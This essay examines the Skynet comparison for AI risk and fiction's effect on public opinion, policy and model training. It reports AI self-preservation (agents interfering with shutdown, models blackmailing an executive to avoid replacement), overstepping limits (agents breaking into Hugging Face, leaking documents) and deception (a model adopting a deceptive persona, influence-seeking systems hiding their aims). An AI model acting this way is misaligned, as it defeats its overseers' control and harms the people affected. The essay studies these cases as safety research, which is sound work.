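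Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad thinks such cases depend on very simple systems or crude rewards, while language models understand a good deal about morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

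That answer is weak evidence about what such a system would do, because a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently during a task. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave AI agents tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish. This does not show that they had a separate motive of self-preservation, but instrumental convergence does not require one, because the goal of finishing the task would be enough reason to avoid shutdown.

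Tarsney examines how much of the thesis is true. His model agent maximises expected utility, meaning it chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards. He assigns its final goals at random, without favouring any outcome, and asks whether it would be more likely than not to pursue power. He finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may have limited predictive value, because one cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, control of a bank might be worth more than control of a shipyard to one agent but less to another.

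The thesis is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Skynet starts close to that position because the government has connected it to everything and trusts it to run the country's defences. A forecast would have to explain how an AI came to be in that position, which the film takes for granted.

### Self-awareness and personality

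In *Terminator 2*, the trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not require self-awareness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander suspects that self-awareness may turn out to be an illusion or a rather boring computational property, and does not expect it to be an extra ingredient that someone has to add. A related Astral Codex Ten page is headed with a bet that computers without self-awareness can do whatever people think requires it.

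"Self-aware" can mean having conscious experience or having information about oneself. To resist a shutdown, a system needs some information about itself, such as which program it is and how its operators could stop it, but it could have this without feeling anything. Brooks warns that "suitcase words" (Minsky's term) such as "learn" and "understand" cover many different abilities, and that people who hear them applied to a machine assume it has all the abilities a person would have.

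The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related criticism in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024). Films give machines such as HAL and *Star Wars*'s C-3PO humanlike personalities, and he thinks this encourages people to expect greed and ambition from real AI. He points out that the software driving Waymo's robot taxis resets after every ride, so it cannot make longer-term plans.

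Lee expects useful AI to overcome obstacles within a task without choosing its own larger goals. A science chatbot might tell its user that hacking into someone else's data centre would speed up an experiment, but he sees no reason to give it the power to hack. Rojas recounts how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which required neither greed nor ambition. So Lee could be right about AI's personality and still have underestimated the danger.

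### Humanoid bodies

Androids take up most of the films' running time and are the hardest part to defend. Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, calls belief in them the "Skynet fallacy", arguing that a machine at war would have no economic reason to build humanoid robot soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist.

Yglesias does not defend the androids either. He is interested in the danger of the nuclear attack, which happens off screen, and nobody doubts that a computer can fire a missile. When the BBC reassured its readers that AI was a long way from controlling a body, he called the point a red herring.

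One reader of skluug's post objected that the Terminator films spend hours on physical fights for every few minutes on Skynet. Viewers may conclude that AI is dangerous only when it has a body, and feel safe from software running in a data centre. Anyone who defends the Skynet comparison has to correct this impression, even if they are right about Skynet itself.

### One machine

Lee begins his article with *The Imitation Game* (2014), a film in which Alan Turing and about six mathematicians seem to break Germany's wartime codes by themselves. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Lee thinks predictions of AI catastrophe often simplify events in the same way, replacing the exceptional hero with one exceptional machine. His main example is Bostrom's "singleton", a single entity that gains control of the world.

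Lee expects any company that wants to profit from a powerful AI model to run many copies of it for different customers, because a single copy cannot make efficient use of all the computing power available. Similarly, 60 men cannot dig a hole 60 times as fast as one man. People could then ask their own AI for help against a dangerous one. A person playing against the best chess software will lose, but would have a much fairer fight with the help of other powerful chess software.

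This defence assumes that the copies will not fail together. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a catastrophe could involve many AI systems. In the first version, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and less good at pursuing goals that are hard to measure, such as actual safety. Society gradually comes to serve the measurable goals, and people lose the ability to change its course.

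The second version ends suddenly. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. People come to depend on these systems, and a war, cyberattack or natural disaster then sets off a series of failures from which people cannot recover. During these failures, the owner of a personal AI assistant might discover that it has the same fault as the other systems.

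Lee also objects to the figure of the misunderstood genius. Some people argue that a superintelligent AI's advice would be too sophisticated for humans to judge, so a human veto could only make decisions worse. Lee replies that the real Turing explained his machine to his superiors and taught his methods to other mathematicians. He expects AI to explain its recommendations too, which would let people keep control of the larger decisions. One reader answered that countries and companies would still have to follow their AI's advice or be defeated by rivals that followed theirs. An explanation that people can follow may also leave out the facts that would have made them reject the advice.

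### The moment when everything changes

Skynet goes online on 4 August and becomes self-aware 25 days later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an even faster intelligence explosion, of the kind Good described, in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. skluug therefore thinks the film is fairly faithful to the scenario that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, though not to every scenario in the field.

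Lee compares such a moment to the red pill that Neo takes in *The Matrix*. He argues that AI already helps to build AI, and that nothing sudden has followed. In its Llama 3.1 paper, Meta mentioned more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to create or filter training data. Meta also credited more people, 736 for Llama 3.1 compared with about 170 for Llama 2. Lee predicted that within a few years AI might write 80, 90 or 95% of the code for the next generation of models, but that there would be no clear moment when it took over the job.

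So far this prediction has held up well. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, by its own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share rose very fast, but nobody could name the day on which Claude took over most of the coding.

The prediction leaves open whether a sudden acceleration could still come. One of Lee's readers objected that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI removes the last human bottlenecks. If a new model takes 100 days of human work, and AI can do its share almost instantly, then automating 80% of the work leaves 20 days and makes progress five times as fast. Automating 95% leaves five days, and automating 99% leaves one. Going from 95% to 99% therefore makes progress another five times as fast, the same speedup as automating the first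 80%.

Lee expects future systems to be more complex and to need more people, so the human part of the work would not shrink in this way. Faster programming also does not remove the months of computing time that training takes. Another reader compared AI to self-driving cars, where the last 20% of the problem contains the worst cases. The 2026 figure fits both Lee's view and his critic's, because they disagree about a stage that AI had not yet reached.

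Brooks has a different reason to doubt that machines will learn "at a geometric rate", as in the film. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate an iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but no iPhone that year had more than 256. Growth stopped once the device could hold a reasonable person's entire music collection. The example shows that an exponential trend can end abruptly, but it doesn't show when a particular trend will end.

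Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he took this as a sign that AI was far from being able to improve AI. That may have been a fair description at the time, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at one of the companies that build it. Brooks could say that these systems still do not "understand" code as people do, but the argument about self-improvement depends on whether they can write code.

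### A world that has otherwise stayed the same

Brooks uses the term "Hollywood scenarios" for plots in which one technology has advanced enormously and almost nothing else has changed. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999), a man reads a printed newspaper while a walking, talking robot serves him breakfast, and in *Blade Runner* (1982), a detective calls an almost human android from a pay phone. Brooks thinks many AI researchers make the same mistake. He argues that before anyone built a murderous superintelligence, there would be less intelligent machines that were merely belligerent, and before those, machines that were only grumpy or annoying. People would have years of experience with them and would adapt both the machines and the world.

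Brooks adds that technology spreads slowly. In 2017 America's nuclear missiles still relied on eight-inch floppy disks. He said self-driving cars would take decades, not years, and noted that nobody had deployed them 30 years after a van drove itself along a German motorway. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers by the time Lee wrote in 2024. That was 37 years after the van's drive, which fits Brooks's general rule, but only seven years after his essay.

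*Terminator 2* shows less of this mistake than Brooks's other examples. In a passage that Yglesias quotes, the military first puts the manufacturer's computers into its stealth bombers. The bombers fly without crews and have a perfect record. The bill to fund Skynet passes only after this, and people hand over their defences because the earlier machines were reliable.

Experience with weaker machines will help only if those machines fail in instructive ways. *What failure looks like* describes a world that has used AI for years in business, government and policing, and where people broadly understand the danger. Influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. If people dealt well with the small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into stronger measures. Brooks is probably right that very capable AI will not arrive in an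 unprepared world, but he gives no reason to think the preparation will be adequate.

### A war that people can win

The human resistance in the Terminator films has a reasonable chance of winning, and the machines never do anything especially clever. skluug suspects there would be no film otherwise. If superintelligence is possible, the real danger would be "worse than Terminator", because people would have no chance in a war against a superintelligence. Anyone who rejects the comparison because of this difference is saying that the film is too optimistic.

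Matthews had used Christiano's two scenarios to show how an AI disaster would differ from the film. He took "influence" in the second, sudden scenario to mean that AI systems would become very good at persuading people. Christiano corrected him in a comment that skluug quotes, saying that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that he thought this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

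But Christiano does not expect a war like the one in the films. In the same discussion he said that people would presumably lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail. His post imagines military leaders who give an order to their automated forces and find that nothing happens. They might panic and try to respond, but their response would depend on the same machines.

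The heroes of *Terminator 2* try to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. Yglesias prefers the third film on this point because in it the destruction only delays Skynet. A government that fears falling behind its rivals will restart a military programme after sabotage, and a country that bans the research on its own leaves it to other countries. Yglesias concludes that someone has to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. His argument is about competition between states and does not depend on the films.

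### Whether to tell people it is like the Terminator

skluug suspects that advocates reject the comparison with *The Terminator* because people think the plot is silly and advocates do not want AI risk to sound silly, rather than because of objections to the film's details. Rejecting the comparison could also confuse listeners when they then hear that machines might kill everyone.

The Weeds advertised Piper's interview by asking whether AI would be more like Skynet or the cigarette company Philip Morris. Piper favoured the second comparison. Philip Morris profits from a harmful product, so the comparison may describe AI developers better than Skynet does, but it does not help anyone picture a machine that resists its operators.

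Skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of the search for dangerous asteroids as a precedent for using films to win support. The search gained lasting support from both American parties after a comet hit Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. But in that case the public had seen a real collision in the news, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

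Yglesias suggests how an AI safety researcher might answer someone at a party who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*. The researcher says "basically" yes, sets aside the androids with shotguns, and explains that Skynet was assigned to defend the country and decided that humanity was the threat. Yglesias also argues that if the films annoy complacent AI researchers, more worried ones should embrace them. This argument is weak, because researchers would be equally annoyed by films that misled the public. Yglesias admits that he is not sure it matters whether the public understands the problem.

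Readers of skluug's post replied that the answer should depend on the audience. Busy engineers and officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and many are already sceptical. If they hear a comparison with a film, they may assume the speaker got the worry from the film. Butterick quotes a US congressman who defended light regulation and said that AI's possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots". The remark shows how easily an official can dismiss the film version of the risk without discussing any other.

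Another reader, who had often explained AI risk to people, found that mentioning the Terminator made the risk seem more real to them, not less, especially if he pointed out the differences at once. The post's author later withdrew the charge that rejecting the comparison is "fundamentally dishonest", on the grounds that similarity is largely subjective. Both sides were relying on their own impressions of how listeners react, and one reader proposed testing the competing messages on real audiences.

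## What AI fiction does to public opinion and policy

Researchers have tested messages about AI on real audiences, but they have rarely used *The Terminator* itself. Many scholars start from the belief that fiction misleads the public. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts from AI research, literary studies and other fields. In the 2018 press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, the Society contrasted aggressive Western machines like the Terminator with the friends and tools of Japanese fiction, such as Doraemon, a pudgy cat. It called for more varied portrayals to secure public confidence in AI. But if AI is dangerous, a film that lowers confidence could make people's expectations more accurate.

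Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The academics thought that the media, science-fiction writers and technology companies tell polarised stories about AI, which distract the public from what AI can do. The interviews show that this worry is common among experts, but the study didn't test whether the stories have that effect.

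### What the public compares AI to

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI at Cambridge, sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes and four matching fears. People hope that AI will let them live longer, be free from work, satisfy their desires and hold power over others. They fear losing their humanity, becoming redundant, drifting apart and facing a revolt by their machines, as in *The Terminator*.

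In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked the British public about all eight ideas. Only two, that AI could make life easier and that it could extend life, caused more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops, and some blamed the power of companies or governments. They could have formed that view from business news rather than fiction, and a survey of this kind cannot separate fears that came from films from those that came from elsewhere.

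For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. Of the 11,790 usable answers, 10% compared AI to a tool, 10% to a brain, 9% to a search engine, 8% to an assistant and 8% to a robot. The robot group included people who mentioned the Terminator as well as people who pictured a machine that tries to think, so references to the film probably make up much less than 8% of the answers.

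The shares of comparisons to robots, assistants, teachers and friends all grew during the survey. By Cheng and colleagues' measures, the comparisons became 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer. Most Americans were evidently not picturing a hostile machine when they thought about how AI works. However, the question did not cover what AI might do in future, and a person who compares ChatGPT to a calculator may still fear its successors.

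Friendly fiction could also distort expectations. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says that a fictional machine has to talk to the other characters. She thinks this reinforces the habit of treating fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam worries that, as a result, people trust chatbots' answers without checking them. Both are giving opinions, and Singler says science fiction is not to blame.

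### Films and the fear of killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which would kill without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Newspapers illustrate their reports on the subject with pictures from films. In Good Authority's *The Skynet factor*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* ran a report on a United Nations meeting with a still from *RoboCop* and "Judgment Day" in the headline. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to.

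Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published an experiment on this in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so they had killer robots in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed opinions.

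Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter also found that people supported a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" no more or less than a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers.

With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly six percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of two or three points. But an effect that small could not explain the high level of opposition, so the experiment is still good evidence against the charge that campaigners created widespread fear by choosing a frightening name.

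The experiment provides much less evidence about the effect of decades of films. Most people in the sample, including those who answered the weapons questions first, had known about the Terminator for years. If the films had already changed their views, one more reminder would have added little. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. But if Yudkowsky is right that stories distort people's judgement without their noticing, respondents would not have known to mention science fiction.

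People choose what they watch, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition to the weapons does not show that the films caused the opposition. Someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films that portray them as dangerous. A general interest in what can go wrong with technology could also lead a person both to watch the films and to oppose the weapons.

Heavy viewers of science fiction can be more likely than light viewers to oppose autonomous weapons even if films have no effect on opinion. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 people, 300 are wary of machines by temperament. Of these, 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 80% oppose autonomous weapons. Of the other 700, 20% watch a lot of science fiction and 40% oppose the weapons. Within each group, heavy and light viewers are equally likely to oppose them. The sample then contains 320 heavy viewers, 200 of whom oppose the weapons,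 and 680 light viewers, 320 of whom do. Opposition is 62.5% among heavy viewers and 47% among light viewers, a gap of more than 15 points that arises because wary people make up a larger share of the heavy viewers.

Researchers can adjust for temperament if they have measured it, but they can't be sure they have measured every trait that matters. Random assignment avoids this problem. Young and Carpenter randomly chose who would answer the film questions first, and fans who answered them first were more opposed than other fans. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between watching films and opposition. However, the result shows only that thinking about films affected fans, not that films had made them opponents in the first place.

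Psychologists have also randomly assigned people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoids are, though that idea could still be wrong. A single viewing cannot reproduce the effect of growing up with such films.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics also claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded more like religion than research.

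Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how serious those outcomes would be.

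The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
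| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
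| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen, but only the impact rating in the second experiment did. The third experiment did not reproduce that drop, though it was not an exact repeat, since all 4,800 of its participants were American, while half of the 3,000 in the second were British. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

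The headlines made catastrophe seem only slightly more possible. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the scale's range. The headlines were also news, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times*, and they lack the causes and motives that a film supplies.

The experiments test a claim about public concern, but the critics' complaint is partly about attention and money. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence loses that time for biased hiring software, even if people can worry about both. Hoes is suitably cautious in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

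Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, have nearly the opposite worry. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. They find more concern about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health than about extinction. If they are right, extinction stories are a poor way to win support for AI safety, but for the same reason such stories are unlikely to crowd out other worries.

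### Stories that make a risk feel close

A story may affect people differently from a headline because it lets them imagine an event in someone's life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write such stories about themselves. The participant answers some personal questions, and a language model writes an opening in which a policy risk has become real. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, and the model suggests a few words whenever the participant pauses.

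In the first experiment, with 1,007 participants, one group used the program to imagine waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894, one group used it to imagine a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject. Another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

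People who wrote about the risk felt closer to it than people who read about it, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The writers' policy views differed from the readers' by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding, but by 0.54 on satellites. A difference of 0.54 would put the average writer above about 70% of the readers.

Watching a film is more like reading a ready-made story than writing one, and the effect of reading can be estimated by subtraction. On satellites, the writers' policy views differed by 0.67 standard deviations from those of the group given an unrelated topic and by 0.54 from the readers' views, which leaves about 0.13 for reading. The same calculation gives −0.06 for science funding, and both figures are small enough to be due to chance. For how close people felt to the subject, the effect of reading was 0.52 for satellites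 and 0.44 for science funding. Reading apparently made the subject feel much more personal but hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. Only the satellite story resembles a warning about AI, because the science story was a hopeful one about a girl whose cancer treatment worked.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that views on satellites changed more because fewer people already had firm ones. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. If they are right, films about AI may have had more influence when hardly anyone had an opinion about it than they have in 2026.

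The satellite stories also drew more complaints about plausibility, which made up 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet policy views changed more in this experiment. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that a story can influence people who don't believe it, although the people who complained may not be the ones who changed their minds. Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI, and both measured opinions immediately after the task, when a story's effect is likely to be strongest.

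### Two presidents and two films

A film may have a large effect on policy if a president watches it, even if it has little effect on the average voter. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts the best-known case in *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting on another subject, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's computers. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in securing government computers and communications.

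Reagan's question and Vessey's answer are good evidence that *WarGames* brought the subject to the president's attention. It is harder to show that he would not have issued the directive without the film. He signed it fifteen months later, and in the summer of 1983 the press was also reporting on Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Specialists had worried for much longer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him.

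The film therefore carried an expert's warning to someone who could act on it. But the directive dealt with the break-in, the more ordinary half of the plot, not the computer's mistake, so the case does not show that a film's picture of AI shaped policy.

The evidence that a film influenced Biden's AI policy is weaker. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

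Reed watched the film with Biden, so there is little reason to doubt that Biden saw it. But Reed did not say that the film had changed the order, and he also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The White House had already published principles for AI in October 2022 and met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. No one has identified a question that Biden asked because of the film or a clause that it inspired, so the anecdote is not yet evidence that the film influenced policy.

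### Terminators at the Pentagon

Reynolds sees two risks in how defence officials such as Selva and Work talk about Terminators. This language may encourage an arms race, since no side wants to be without them. It may also distract from more ordinary military uses of AI, such as processing data, analysing intelligence and helping to choose targets. In 2023 he cited the software company Palantir's claim that its products were already informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

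Officials also use "science fiction" to mean something that does not exist yet. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that AI is science fiction to people who have not had a chance to use it, and that the military had to make them believe it was real. Shanahan was dealing with colleagues who expected too little of AI, whereas critics of the Terminator image usually complain that it makes people expect too much.

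Reynolds documents what officials said but does not show that films affected their decisions. His own examples suggest that spending did not follow the Terminator image. While Selva and Work were talking about Terminators, the Pentagon was moving toward programmes such as Project Maven, which processes data for human analysts and commanders. If films had determined what the military wanted, one would expect more humanoid soldiers and less data processing. The image may have diverted outside scrutiny from programmes like Maven, but nobody has measured that.

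Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, is another doubtful case. Critics nicknamed it "Star Wars" after he announced it, so the nickname cannot have caused the plan. David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned in 1985 because he did not think anyone could make the software trustworthy, an objection that had nothing to do with the nickname. By contrast, the American military has used fiction deliberately when it has experimented with fictional scenarios as an aid to planning.

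### Whether risk narratives narrow what governments consider

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends the argument from fiction to the stories people tell in earnest about the future. It compares three texts. In the first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity and calls for an international "off switch". In the second, the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and free markets as the source of nearly everything good. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) fears that AI will deepen existing injustice unless the communities it affects gain power over it.

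Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the author's own remedy. A government that accepts one of these stories will see only a few options, such as a global halt or no regulation at all, and will neglect gradual measures it could revise as evidence comes in. They see the same thinking in actual policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as if danger increased steadily with computing power.

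The argument is weakest in linking the texts to the laws. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and they recommend interviews to find out. A manifesto and a law can share a similar assumption without one having led to the other. Officials may choose a computing threshold because computing power is easy to measure, and risk categories because product-safety law already uses them. The three texts also come from especially committed authors, so they may make the debate look more rigid than it is.

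Some of Oldenburg and Papyshev's own examples fit their argument badly. Britain's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks alongside misuse and effects on society, and they praise it for drawing on evidence from both. In the United States, Trump replaced Biden's approach in 2025 with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so Biden's story about risk did not bind the government for long. A different story may have taken over, in which regulation is an obstacle in a race. Opponents of regulation can also use fiction to help rule out options. In his manifesto, Andreessen groups worries about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, which makes them easier to dismiss without considering them.

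The experiments give Oldenburg and Papyshev's argument little support. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took extinction somewhat more seriously without becoming reliably less concerned about present harms. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results suggest that stories have less effect on people with settled views, and most officials who work on AI probably have settled views. But the participants were members of the public, who did not have to draft laws or choose which bills would get a hearing. An official could care about every risk and still never receive a proposal for the gradual measures that Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer. Testing their argument would require records of which options officials considered, which they dropped, and the reasons they gave at the time.

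## Whether stories about AI change the systems trained on them

Unlike a film about an asteroid, a story about AI could change the behaviour of what it describes, because language models learn from text that includes novels, film summaries and arguments about rogue AI.

The process would start in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. To predict what a character will do, the model has to learn how such characters usually behave. A detective asks questions, and a butler is polite. "An AI" is also a character, and the model learns about it from news reports, research papers, forum posts and discussions of HAL. Post-training then turns the model into a helpful assistant. The finished product's instructions usually include a statement that it is an AI, so the model draws on what it has learned about how an AI behaves. Post-training changes that pattern in the situations it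 covers, but the older pattern may return in situations it doesn't cover, such as a threat to switch the model off.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a demonstration in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it followed the description and answered in German.

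Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to warnings about AI in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He suggested that a model trained to predict texts about powerful AI with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He was at least as worried about blog posts and research papers as about films, and he called for experiments. Turner later told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people predicted online. This could be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only what they look for, or because the predictions helped to cause the behaviour.

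While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research. The company thought this was probably because transcripts of that research were in the training data. The case involved research records rather than fiction, and Anthropic needed extra measures to remove the behaviour.

### Training models on good and bad AI

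*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled test of Turner's hypothesis. It compared four models that differed mainly in how much text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the largest commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

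The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science-fiction passages and film summaries, and they described an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

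The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the rest to test whether any effect carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

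| Text about AI in the training data | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good AI had a much larger effect than the stories about bad AI. Adding thousands of documents about bad AI for each question raised the share of misaligned answers by only six points, to roughly chance level, and had no effect in other situations. Ordinary web text may already contain so much about bad AI that adding a little more has hardly any effect, which would fit the drop in misaligned answers when the researchers removed such text. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, most of it probably not fiction, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect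 came from films and novels.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on stories about good AI. The model trained on stories about bad AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suspect that early exposure to bad behaviour made such behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, some models that received the same documents only late in pretraining were still worse after post-training.

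These results partly support the critics of Turner's hypothesis. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has much less influence on a model's alignment than either teaching it values or training it on problems with checkable answers. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. In the main experiment, the effect of the bad stories did disappear. But the benefit of the good stories lasted, which would be surprising if post-training simply overrode what came before.

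The study used no reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training with rewards that companies now use heavily. It trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A model's choice between two written answers also does not show what it would do as an agent with access to someone's email.

### The blackmail tests

In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers had 16 models from several companies play an agent that handles email at a fictional firm. The agent reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that day. In the main version, the agent also has instructions to serve American interests, while the firm is moving in a different direction. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

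The researchers then separated the two pressures. In one version, they kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals by having the emails say that the new model would have the same priorities. In another, they kept the conflict but guaranteed that the agent would stay in place, and tested whether it would leak confidential documents to a rival firm. The table shows how often five of the models took the harmful action in 100 attempts.

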